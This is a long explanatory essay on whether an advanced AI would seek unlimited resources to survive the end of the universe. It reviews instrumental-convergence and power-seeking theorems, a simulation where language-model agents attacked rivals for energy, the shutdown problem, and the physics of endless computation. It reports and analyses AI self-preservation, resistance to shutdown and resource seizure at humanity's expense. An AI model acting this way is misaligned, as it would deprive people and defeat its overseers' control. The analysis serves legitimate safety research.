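# Would an advanced AI use resources without limit? The argument from endless survival and the objection that it rests on unproven physics

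## The argument in five steps, and who has made it

According to the argument from endless survival, a very advanced AI would never have enough energy. Energy might allow it to exist forever, which would be worth more than anything else it could use the energy for, so it would keep taking and using more. This would be bad for people, who need some of the same energy and matter to stay alive. Most of the wider debate about whether advanced AI would take resources away from humanity concerns the coming decades, but this argument depends on how the universe ends. Critics answer that nobody has shown endless existence to be physically possible.

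The argument borrows a few ideas from physics and one from the theory of choice.

Entropy is a measure of disorder, and in an isolated system it cannot fall. As it rises, less of the system's energy can do useful work, such as driving a computation. The energy that still can is called free energy. A mug of hot tea in a cold kitchen has some, because the difference in temperature could run a tiny engine. Two hours later the same energy has spread through the room, and no temperature difference is left to run the engine. In the 1850s Lord Kelvin extended this reasoning to the universe as a whole. It points to a far future with no free energy left, called heat death. In *How to Survive the End of the Universe*, Alexey Turchin estimates that all processes will end between 10^100 and 10^200 years from now, if nothing more abrupt happens first. Computers run on free energy, so heat death would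 stop any AI that had not found a way round it.

The idea from the theory of choice is expected utility. To score an action, list its possible outcomes, multiply the value of each (u) by its probability (p), and add up the results:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Suppose an AI can use a store of energy to gain 100 units of utility for certain, or put it into a project with a one-in-a-million chance of gaining a billion units. The project's expected utility is 1,000 units, so an AI that maximizes expected utility picks it, even though it will almost certainly end up with nothing. If the possible gain were larger, the AI would accept even lower odds. If the possible gain is infinite, the expected utility is infinite at any probability above zero.

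### The five steps

1. An AI with an open-ended goal, one that never counts as finished, has reason to keep existing.
2. Existence without end may be physically possible.
3. Endless existence would be worth so much that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.
4. More energy always raises that chance.
5. Therefore the AI spends energy without limit, and the energy is there to be spent.

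In step 1, survival is an instrumental goal, meaning that the AI pursues it because it helps achieve some other goal, so the step does not require the AI to fear death. A machine built to prove theorems can prove more of them if it still exists next year, and if there is always another theorem to prove, it always has a reason to keep existing. Endless existence is highly valuable to this machine in step 3 for the same reason, since it would let the machine prove theorems forever.

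Step 2 asserts only a possibility, and even a small probability is enough because step 3 multiplies it by an enormous value. Step 4 is a stronger claim than it looks, because the conclusion depends on the word "always". If some finite store of energy made the AI as safe as it could ever be, the AI would have no reason to collect more. Step 5 draws the conclusion but also adds a factual claim about supply that the first four steps don't support.

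### Who has made it

The full argument comes mostly from forum posts and a few papers, which usually give only part of it. The individual steps have large literatures. Step 1 is related to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones. Philosophers still dispute it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reviews the leading defences and argues that none establishes the thesis in a form strong enough to show that AI would seek power and disempower humanity. Physicists have been writing about step 2 since at least 1979, when Freeman Dyson published a paper on life in an ever-expanding universe, and decision theorists have long disagreed about step 3.

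Miessler (2016) gives an early, partial version of the argument in a short blog post, *The Inevitable Purpose of AI Will Be Jailbreaking the Universe*. He lists the threats a civilisation has to outlive, from disease and its own weapons to asteroids and the death of the Sun. The last is entropy, which he says a civilisation could escape only by leaving the universe. He does not know whether anyone can do this, but he is confident that a true AI would make escape from these endings its "primary mission", with heat death the worst of them. He asserts steps 1 and 2 without much argument and does not discuss odds or how much energy the mission would take.

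Turchin, who writes on life extension and catastrophic risk, asked on the online forum LessWrong whether a superintelligent AI will be immortal, and set out two cases. If the AI must die with the universe, it can perform only a finite number of computations, and its task is to create as much value as it can before the end. If it can be immortal, it can perform an infinite number of computations, and its main instrumental goal is to find a way to survive the end of the universe.

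One commenter there supplied step 3, presuming that immortality, if possible, has transfinite value (larger than any finite number), so any finite chance of it overrides every other consideration. The commenter also described how this would affect daily life. If a street carries a 1% risk of a mugging, and a mugging there has a 1% risk of ending in a shooting, the chance of being shot is one in ten thousand. Most people would accept that for a shorter walk home, but somebody with eternity to lose could never use the street. Another participant doubted that immortality has transfinite value, because after a couple of millennia, further millennia might add little.

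On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and time, philp satirizes the same reasoning. If the future may be infinite, philp argues, anything with a nonzero chance of protecting it even slightly has infinite expected value. That includes a £4 oat latte, because the drinker has to stay alert to write a crucial forum post. The difficulty is real, because if a rule gives every action the same infinite score, an AI cannot use it to choose gathering energy over buying coffee.

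Turchin's paper is the most developed treatment of the argument, and it is addressed to people. He starts from Bostrom's view that humanity should use the universe's remaining time and matter to produce as much of what humans value as possible. His alternative is to "use all the time and matter" to look for ways to survive the end of the universe. He writes that the possible reward is so large that the search is a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite heavenly reward justifies a religious life. Later he describes the same option as spending most of our resources on "a risky bet with a very high payoff".

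Turchin argues that before anyone places the bet, somebody has to find out how the universe will end and what the chances of surviving it are. That could take a superintelligent AI a few millennia, or it could require billions of years of observation. He also concedes that surviving the end of this universe might not be enough, because the next world might be finite too. Some decisions may still come early, since probes sent out in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would be hard to reprogram later. He therefore wants the need to survive the end of the universe written into the goals of any superintelligent AI that is going to shape civilisation. In the paper he proposes these goals but does not predict that an AI left to itself would adopt them, and a reader who wants that prediction has to get step 1 from another source.

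Donatas Lučiūnas does make the prediction, and he applies it to every rational agent. His post *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible* begins with Pascal's mugging, a variant of Pascal's wager in which a stranger demands money in return for a tiny chance of a huge reward. He takes this to show that if an outcome of infinite utility is possible, the actions that lead to it must dominate the agent's behaviour, however improbable the outcome is. He then appeals to results in logic which, as he reads them, allow that some truths are unknowable. He concludes that nobody can rule out an outcome of infinite utility, so its probability is above zero. An agent that notices this, he argues, will seek power whatever goal its makers gave it.

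Lučiūnas's argument does not involve endless life, energy or cosmology. The infinite outcome could be anything. He needs no physics for step 2 because he relies on a bare logical possibility instead, so a discovery that heat death is inescapable would not affect his reasoning. His argument therefore depends entirely on how it treats infinite value, which is what most of the replies to him criticize.

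He later made a second argument that avoids infinities. *Alignment is not intelligent* is largely a transcript of his debate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He argues that an agent cannot be sure what it will want in the future, so the intelligent course is to prepare for as many goals as possible, and preparing for any goal means acquiring power. Claude objected that moderate capabilities might be enough for most of the preferences an agent could come to have. Lučiūnas answered that more power always gives more options, which he took to be true by definition. That may be so, but an extra option can be worth less than the resources needed to get it. Lučiūnas also accepted that the argument would not apply to an AI with a built-in limit on how far ahead it plans, though he considered such an AI to have limited intelligence. Claude eventually conceded, but this is weak evidence for the argument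 because chatbots can be persuaded to agree with many claims.

The version with the most astrophysics is by SC2_Alexandros (2025), a pseudonymous writer whose post LessWrong's moderators rejected as below their standard for new users. SC2_Alexandros argues that an AI planning over billions or trillions of years would treat the Sun's hydrogen as a company treats an oil reserve. Heavier stars burn faster, and by the post's formula, halving a star's mass cuts its brightness about elevenfold and makes it last about 5.7 times as long. The AI would therefore remove gas from the Sun so that the rest burned more slowly. The formula describes stars of roughly 2 to 20 solar masses, so its figures are only a rough guide for the Sun. Earth's biosphere would freeze, and SC2_Alexandros argues that this could happen even under an AI instructed to make humanity last as long as possible. This version uses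 a very long but finite horizon and does not require endless survival.

### Three meanings of "unlimited"

These writers agree that an advanced AI's use of resources could be unlimited, and they do not mean the same thing by it.

In one sense the word refers to an infinite quantity, more energy than any number can express. Living for ever does not necessarily take that much. In Dyson's scheme, as philp summarises it from a popular science video, digital minds cool down, think more slowly and hibernate for longer and longer stretches, so that a finite battery lasts for two trillion trillion trillion subjective years and possibly for ever. An AI would need an infinite supply only if its total energy use grew without limit, for example because it insisted on thinking at a steady pace with steady energy use. None of the writers above commits himself to that assumption. The commenter on Turchin's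 question and the first of Lučiūnas's arguments do rely on infinite value, but an outcome of infinite value might take only a finite amount of energy.

"Unlimited" can also mean that the agent would always prefer more resources, however many it has. Lučiūnas's second argument needs only this sense. Step 4 is meant to show that an AI's desire for resources is unlimited in this way, because an AI whose chances of survival improve with every additional joule never has a reason to stop acquiring energy.

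Finally, "unlimited" can mean everything that can be reached. That amount is huge but finite because, as Turchin notes, the expansion of the universe limits how much matter anyone can ever reach. His proposal to use all available time and matter is unlimited in this sense. So is the plan that SC2_Alexandros describes, except that the AI there controls everything within reach and uses it as slowly as possible. This AI does not spend energy without limit, though its slow use would be no comfort to people on a darkened Earth.

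The threat to people depends on an AI wanting resources without limit when the supply is finite. It does not require infinite energy, which might even make things safer. Michael Cohen, an Oxford researcher who co-wrote a paper on how advanced AI might harm humanity, made this point in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*. He said he would be extremely uncertain what would happen with infinite resources, but "in a world with finite resources, there's unavoidable competition for these resources".

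### The objection

Critics hold that the argument rests on physics nobody has established. On the standard view, free energy eventually runs out, so storing more of it would let an AI survive longer but not forever. The proposed ways around this limit rely on processes that no one has observed or knows how to control. In Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, the science writer John Horgan calls people who speculate in this vein "scientific theologians". Turchin himself remarks that the best ideas about surviving the end of the universe can become obsolete within 20 years. His example is the physicist Frank Tipler's scheme for infinite computation in a collapsing cosmos, several of whose predictions have since failed. Defenders reply that they never claimed endless survival was likely. They say that step 3 needs only a probability above zero, and that present-day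 physics is too incomplete to justify a zero. The two sides therefore disagree about whether an AI has any reason to act on a possibility just because nobody has ruled it out.

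## Step 1: why an AI would want to keep existing and gather resources

Step 1 goes back to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, "The Basic AI Drives". According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he worked from microeconomics, the study of how agents with preferences choose, rather than speculating about machine psychology. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) illustrates his point with an AI that always takes whichever action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. Without being programmed to do either, this AI has a reason to keep existing, like the theorem-proving machine, and a reason to collect metal and energy, which let it make more paperclips.

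Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", by which he meant tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objects that the word suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have no drive to file their tax returns, but filing them averts trouble that would interfere with much else they want.

Bostrom applies the same reasoning to any agent whose final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake, concerns the future. He claims only that such agents would care about their survival "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions. He notes that software can copy itself or move to other hardware, so an AI need not care about any particular machine or copy, as long as something keeps pursuing its goal. For this reason, Bostrom considers keeping the goal intact more fundamental than survival. By the same reasoning,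 an AI might accept shutdown if a successor with the same goal took over.

Bostrom argues that an AI would keep gathering resources even after it had enough computers to run on, and even though it has no need to gain social status. More energy and matter would let it run faster and for longer and build backups and defences, all of which would help it survive. Gathering them would also take little effort, because a self-replicating space probe builds copies of itself from whatever it finds. After one successful launch, the copies would gradually colonize much of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to compute better plans for the planet and to guard it.

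Bostrom concludes that a very wide range of final goals would give an AI the instrumental goal of acquiring resources without limit. These include some goals that look modest, because an AI can never be quite certain that it has achieved them, a point that matters more in step 4. But his conclusion is about an AI with mature technology and no serious rivals. An AI without efficient ways to collect and convert resources may find that expansion isn't worth the effort. Rivals may already have taken the available resources, and Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how an AI would reason if it suspected that it had equals.

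### A model of an agent that takes resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument about resources into mathematics. Their universe consists of n separate regions, each of which is in some state. At every time step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. Each action changes the state of its region, and it may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. After a finite number of steps the agent halts, and only the final state counts. Its utility is the sum of what it gets from each region:

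U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent picks whichever feasible strategy makes U largest. If Uᵢ is the same for every state of region i, the agent is indifferent to that region's final state and acts there only to serve its goals in other regions.

The important assumption is that the agent has a "cheap lunch" available, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares define as a plan for one region that always returns the resources the agent put in and at some point yields extra. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. They also assume that having more resources never hurts, because the agent can leave them unused.

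They prove three theorems. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region and a cheap lunch is available there that doesn't disturb its best plan for everywhere else. Then at least one optimal strategy takes the lunch or something like it. This is a weak result, since the agent might do equally well by leaving the region alone. Next, let u be the best the agent can do elsewhere without the region's resources, and v what it can do with them. If v is greater than u, every optimal strategy extracts something from the region. The last theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. Let Δ be the largest difference the region's state can make to its utility. If

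v > u + Δ

then again every optimal strategy extracts something. For example, say people live in the region, the agent can reach 1,000 units elsewhere without their resources and 1,050 with them, and the fate of the region matters to it by at most 30 units. It will take from them. If their region mattered by 80 units, the theorem would not apply.

A toy example called the Bit Universe shows how much an agent might take. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible, and gives some regions more weight than others. If it gives the human region no weight, and the other regions have enough 0s left to fix, it burns every bit in the human region or all but one. If it does give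 the human region weight, it still changes it, burning the 0s or setting them to 1 until at most one is left.

How far the theorems apply to the real world depends on whether cheap lunches, meaning actions that yield more resources than they use, exist where people live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think they clearly do. Each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day (about 3 kilowatt-hours), and the living matter on it holds around 100 million joules. They argue that anyone who claims an indifferent AI would leave Earth alone must show that taking Earth's energy, on top of the larger supply in space, would use more resources than it yields. They expect an AI to trade with people only while trade gains it more than force would.

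The theorems are weaker than this, since extracting "something" could mean putting up one solar panel. The agent also knows everything relevant and exists outside its universe, so nothing can destroy it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that this makes self-preservation awkward to study, and that they could include death only by adding a special rule that removes all the agent's effective actions if certain regions enter certain states. The model therefore supports the claim about resources much better than the claim about survival.

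### Do the theorems show that AI would seek power?

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the mathematics but thinks it falls well short of the feared conclusion. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, an AI might find resources useful for most of its goals and still be unwilling to ruin humanity to get them. A theorem about what is useful for a goal does not settle what an agent with several goals will do, or how much harm it will accept to get resources.

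He finds the theorems about indifferent agents true and unsurprising, and compares their indifference to his own toward the coffee beans he grinds every morning. For agents that do care, the weight on the human region is an input to the model, and designers could make it large. The agent would then bring resources into the human region from elsewhere. Designers could also have an AI estimate the probability that people would judge an act non-catastrophic. The AI could then multiply the act's utility by that probability, or refuse the act if the probability is too low.

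The point about weights is only a partial answer, because in the Bit Universe an agent that cares a great deal about the human region still overwrites it with 1s. People would be safe only if the agent valued the region in roughly the way they do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is unlikely without careful design, because human preferences are complicated, but Thorstad is right that they assert this rather than derive it from the model.

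Most later theorems build on a different model, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), in which an agent moves between states that each carry a reward. They take any assignment of rewards to states, shuffle it in every possible way, and count how often a given move comes out best. Moves that keep more options open tend to come out best more often. Shutdown comes out best less often because it is a single state that leads only to itself. If an agent can choose between shutdown and four other states in which it could stay for good, a random shuffle puts the highest reward on shutdown one time in five. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that an agent which barely discounts the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

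Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting the ways its values could be shuffled. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her might value the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more shuffles that favour crime. This doesn't make the person more likely to commit a crime, because their values came from upbringing and moral learning, not from shuffling. Thorstad also shows that the theorem can support the opposite conclusion. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland now offers the most options, so by the same count most agents would go there. If that is right, designers have an easy fix. But if a clever agent would recognise that Dreamland is equivalent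 to shutdown, then counting states is not a good guide to what it would do.

As evidence about the values of current systems, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could identify the moral problem, but a refusal in a chat is weak evidence of how an agent with real power would act.

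Tarsney (2025) gives the best reply to the sceptics in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defending a limited version of the claim. He measures power by the range of gambles open to an agent, where a gamble assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. He then imagines an agent that maximizes expected utility and has randomly drawn goals, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one situation offers every gamble that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra gambles extend the range in every direction, the agent will almost surely choose that situation, and will accept some sacrifice or risk to reach it.

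Survival fits this scheme well. A destroyed agent has only one gamble left, which is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent can choose that same gamble by doing nothing, and it has others too. Energy, money and computing power fit less well, because Tarsney has to assume that they help with any goal, which he admits is quite an idealization.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and he also proves that no general measure of power can rank all of them in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will do. His proof uses two offers, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 25% and leaves the rest at about 8.3% each. An agent that likes nine outcomes and dreads one prefers the first offer, which guarantees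 it a good result. An agent that wants just one of the ten prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of 11%. Which offer gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

Tarsney thinks the prediction becomes much more useful for an AI with a good chance at near-absolute power, because almost any agent would want the ability to bring about almost any outcome. In a world of many competing powers, where trying to gain more is risky, the prediction may be of little use. He doesn't claim that real AIs will have random goals, and he leaves open when an agent seeking power for itself would also seek to take it from others. So his result strengthens the case that an AI would seek to survive, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's doubts about disempowerment.

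Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from random desires. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open, but argues that disempowering people could close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, raise a problem for both sides. Training, technology and designers' intentions will probably shape the goals of actual AIs, so results about random goals may be true but have little to do with the systems people build.

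### Language models in a simulated world

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents run by eight existing language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into a simulation on a 30-by-30 grid, modelled on an older simulation called Sugarscape. Moving uses 2 units of energy and standing still uses 1, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can collect energy from the grid, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions described the world and the possible actions but did not tell the agents to survive.

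In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other energy available. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the instructions described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero.

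In another test the researchers told an agent to fetch treasure. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the path ran through lethal poison, compliance fell from 100% to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku but stayed at 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The samples appear small, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. That would fit six trials per model and condition, so 83.3% may mean five attacks out of six. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. The effect of the word "game" suggests that some agents were responding to how the scenario was described.

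The results also fit Omohundro's reasoning less well than they seem to. An agent that stays alive only to fetch the treasure gains nothing by saving itself and leaving the treasure behind, unless it expects another chance. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models picked up survival habits from their training data, which would make survival more like a learned reflex than a means to a goal. In a world with two rich patches of energy, agents run by GPT-4o kept exploring after they had enough, but those run by GPT-4.1-mini settled down. Experiments on runaway maximizing are more relevant to step 4.

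### What the goal has to be like

The argument from endless survival works only if the AI has a goal that gives it a reason to keep existing no matter how many years have passed. Many goals would eventually stop giving it one.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" suggests that even a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to survive, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that this reason lasts only until the robot has fetched the coffee. Goals such as proving theorems or making as many paperclips as possible are never finished.

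For an AI to want to survive, survival also has to serve its goals taken together. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that survival can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with the whole set. For example, an AI might want both to prove theorems and to obey its operators. If they tell it to stop, the first goal gives it a reason to continue and the second gives it a reason to stop. What it does depends on how much weight it gives each goal.

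The AI's goal must last as well. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* questions the usual assumption that a rational agent will protect its goals. It argues that dropping a goal does not make an agent fail to take the means required by any goal it has, because it no longer has the one it dropped. One answer is that the agent still has the goal when it chooses whether to drop it. If it wants as many proofs as possible over all time, it can foresee that dropping the goal will mean fewer of them. This answer works only for goals about the long run. The paper is about goal preservation, so an AI could still have reason to survive even if the paper is right. But an AI that stopped caring about theorems would lose its reason to keep proving them for ever.

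The easiest way for step 1 to fail is through discounting, which means counting a benefit for less the later it comes. Suppose an AI counts each year 1% less than the one before. The first year has a weight of 1, the next 0.99, the one after that 0.9801, and so on. Even if the years never end, the weights add up to a finite total:

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

The share of this total that comes after year n is 0.99ⁿ. The first 69 years account for half of it, and everything after year 1,000 accounts for about 0.004%.

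This AI would hardly care whether it lived for ever. If all years were equally good, and it had to choose between a guaranteed existence of exactly 1,000 years and a gamble that would either destroy it at once or let it exist for ever, it would refuse the gamble when the chance of destruction was above about 1 in 23,000. It would place half of its total weight on years more than a billion years from now only if it discounted by no more than about 0.00000007% a year. With no discounting, the endless years would add up to an infinite total, which step 3 depends on.

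But discounting does not make an AI safe. Bostrom concludes that even an agent that discounts the future steeply would keep expanding. Today it places almost no value on resources gained 100 million years from now, but it places equally little on the resources it would spend launching a probe then. If launching probes is worthwhile when the time comes, the agent will launch them, though it won't give up much now for the distant future. And an AI that cared only about the next 69 years could still want the energy that people need during those years.

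Step 1 needs only familiar facts, such as that computers use energy and that a machine can do more work if it lasts longer. It doesn't require speculative physics. Benson-Tilsen and Soares let their agent act for a finite number of steps, and Tarsney assumes a finite number of outcomes. An AI that was certain the universe would end in a trillion years would still have a reason to keep proving theorems until then.

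## Step 2 under known physics: whether thought can go on for ever

A theorem-proving AI can go on for ever only if it can always pay for the next theorem. Suppose it has a fixed store of energy. If every theorem costs the same, the store runs out. If the cost keeps falling fast enough, the store can last. Say the first theorem costs one unit of energy, the second half a unit, the third a quarter, and so on:

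1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

If the first theorem takes one unit of energy to prove and each later theorem takes half as much as the one before, two units are enough to prove infinitely many. With a finite store of energy, step 2 therefore needs the energy used per thought to keep falling towards zero.

Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). This minimum, called the Landauer limit, falls as the universe expands and cools. *Universe creation on a computer* concludes that the total number of bits processed might still be infinite even though free energy runs down, because the energy needed per bit also falls.

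### Dyson's scheme

Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, worked out how a society might exploit this. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure, not its material, so it could move from flesh to something better suited to the cold, perhaps a cloud of charged dust grains. He also assumed a scaling law, under which a copy of a creature at half the temperature, in surroundings at half the temperature, would have the same experiences at half the speed. He thought the equations of quantum mechanics made this law plausible, but admitted that no experiment could yet test it.

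On these assumptions a thinker at temperature T uses power

P = k f Q T²

Here Q is the number of bits of entropy a thinker produces in one moment of consciousness, and f is a constant set so that a human at about 300 K has one such moment per second. Dyson estimated Q at 10^23 bits for one person and 10^33 for humanity. The temperature is squared because a colder thinker uses less energy per thought and has fewer thoughts per second. Halving the temperature halves both, which cuts the power to a quarter.

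Slowing down is not enough, because the thinker also has to get rid of its waste heat. Dyson proved that as a radiator cools, the most heat it can give off falls as the cube of its temperature, faster than the thinker's power use falls. Below a certain temperature, the thinker makes heat faster than it can lose it. By his formula, a society as complex as ours, with as many electrons to radiate heat as Earth's biosphere contains, could not cool below about 10^-21 K. Stuck at that temperature, it would use energy at a steady rate until none was left.

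Dyson's solution was for the society to hibernate for longer and longer stretches while its radiator keeps working. In his example, both the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake fall as t^(-3/8), where t is the age of the universe. The rate of thought then falls as t^(-3/4) and the average power as t^(-9/8).

To see what this achieves, divide the future into periods, each of which doubles the age of the universe. Each period contains about 19% more thoughts than the one before, and uses about 8% less energy. If the first period takes one unit of energy, the whole future takes

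1 + 0.917 + 0.917² + 0.917³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.917) ≈ 12

The corresponding sum for thoughts is 1 + 1.19 + 1.19² + …, which grows without limit, so twelve units of energy are enough for an infinite number of thoughts. Dyson showed that any exponent between 1/3 and 1/2 would work, not just 3/8.

He estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity would need 6 × 10^30 joules for all future time, which the Sun gives off in a few hours. But the society would have to think more and more slowly. To have ten times as many thoughts in total, it would have to wait until the universe was 10,000 times as old, though it would not notice the delay.

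Dyson assumed a universe whose expansion was slowing down. He also considered a collapsing universe, but there the sky would heat up, and a society would need infinite energy for a finite amount of thought.

### The temperature of the horizon

In 1998 astronomers reported that the expansion is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, meaning dark energy whose density never changes. It surrounds every observer with a cosmic horizon at a fixed distance, and quantum theory predicts that such a horizon gives off faint heat, much as Stephen Hawking predicted for black holes. The temperature is

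T = ħH / 2πk

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and H is the expansion rate. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, calculate that under a cosmological constant the rate will settle at about 59 kilometres per second for every megaparsec (3.3 million light years) of distance. That gives a horizon temperature of about 2.3 × 10^-30 K. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, give 2.7 × 10^-30 K, which fits today's slightly faster rate.

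Dyson's scheme fails because of this tiny temperature. His thinker has to keep getting colder, but heat flows only from warmer things to cooler ones, and eventually nothing around it is cooler than the horizon. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 2000) considers two ways around this. A refrigerator could keep the thinker colder than its surroundings, but running one uses energy. The thinker might instead try to run an engine on the horizon's heat, but it would first need something colder than the horizon, and cooling that object would take more free energy than the engine could return. The energy needed for each thought therefore stops falling, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

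Nobody has detected heat from the cosmic horizon, which is about 10^30 times colder than the present sky. So the standard case against endless thought also relies on physics that has not been tested directly, though it follows from theories that have been very successful elsewhere.

A worked example shows how many erasures a finite store can buy. The Sun's mass is about 2 × 10^30 kilograms, and by E = mc² its whole mass-energy is about 1.8 × 10^47 joules. The number of bits an AI could erase with it is

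N = E / (kT ln 2)

At the 2.7 K of today's background radiation, each erasure takes at least 2.6 × 10^-23 joules, so the Sun's energy is enough for about 7 × 10^69 erasures. At the horizon temperature, each takes 2.2 × 10^-53 joules, and the Sun's energy is enough for about 8 × 10^99. Using Dyson's figure of 10^33 bits for each moment of humanity's life, the larger total would last humanity about 2.5 × 10^59 years at its present speed of thought. More Suns would increase the total in proportion, but it would always be finite.

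Converting all of the Sun's mass into usable energy, as in this example, is a generous assumption. According to Sandberg and colleagues, a star radiates away less than 0.1 per cent of its mass over its life.

### Whether the scheme works without a cosmological constant

Krauss and Starkman also argued that thought could not go on for ever in any expanding universe. They accepted Dyson's scaling law for the sake of argument but disputed his hibernation proposal.

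A sleeper needs an alarm clock. The clock uses energy and, like the thinker, cannot run below a certain temperature. It also has a finite number of parts, so it will eventually break, and nobody can repair it if everyone is asleep.

Cooling becomes harder too. The background radiation thins out so quickly that a given particle will only ever meet a finite number of photons. After the last one, the thinker has lost thermal contact with the sky. Dyson's formula for the radiator also stops applying once the wavelength of the heat is much longer than the radiator itself. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a cosmological constant solves the problem of lost contact, because the horizon never stops radiating. The same radiation, however, prevents endless cooling.

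Krauss and Starkman's most general objection, which does not mention hibernation, is that no finite computer can give off heat infinitely often on finite energy. Each time it gives off heat, it drops to a lower energy state, so it would need infinitely many states with ever smaller gaps between them, which no finite system has. They concluded that consciousness, if it is a form of computation, must end unless it consists of reshuffling the same data for ever.

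According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that his argument survives if analogue computers replace digital ones, though not if the expansion keeps accelerating. An analogue device stores information in quantities that vary continuously, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of states. Dyson had already suggested in his original paper using the angle between two stars as a memory. As the stars move apart, astronomers can measure the angle to more and more digits.

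The capacity of such a memory grows only with the logarithm of time, so each doubling of the universe's age adds the same number of bits. On Dyson's schedule, each doubling contains 19% more thoughts than the one before, so an immortal of this kind would keep a permanent record of a shrinking share of its life.

Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, answer Krauss and Starkman differently. They argue that the lack of an infinite series of ever lower energy states rules out endless thought only if the horizon stays the same size. If the horizon grows, longer wavelengths fit inside it, and new states of lower energy keep becoming available. They call this argument speculative and add that a system that keeps gaining states may not really count as finite, so the argument does little to settle the dispute.

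Freese and Kinney's main result concerns dark energy other than a cosmological constant. Physicists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 for a cosmological constant. Freese and Kinney show that if w stays fixed at any value between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates, but the horizon keeps growing and its temperature falls as 1/t. That is faster than Dyson's thinker needs to cool, so the scheme works again. They also found that some quintessence models, in which dark energy comes from a slowly changing field, allow endless thought and others don't.

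So endless thought might be possible if w is −0.999, but not if it is −1. Lahav and Shah quote a measured value of −0.971 ± 0.021 for a constant w, which is compatible with −1. Future surveys will shrink the error but not to zero, so values just above −1 will remain possible. Defenders of step 2 can fairly say that no measurement of w will ever rule it out, but this gives step 2 very little support, because it would be true even if w were exactly −1.

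A civilisation might also keep thinking for ever by finding new energy. Barrow and Hervik, in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, study universes that expand slightly faster in some directions than in others. Light travelling along one axis then cools more than light travelling along another, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. They show that a civilisation could process unlimited information this way, even if the engine's efficiency fell towards zero and the universe expanded at almost the same rate in every direction. The universe must be open, meaning that space has negative curvature, and have no cosmological constant, because one would smooth out the differences too fast.

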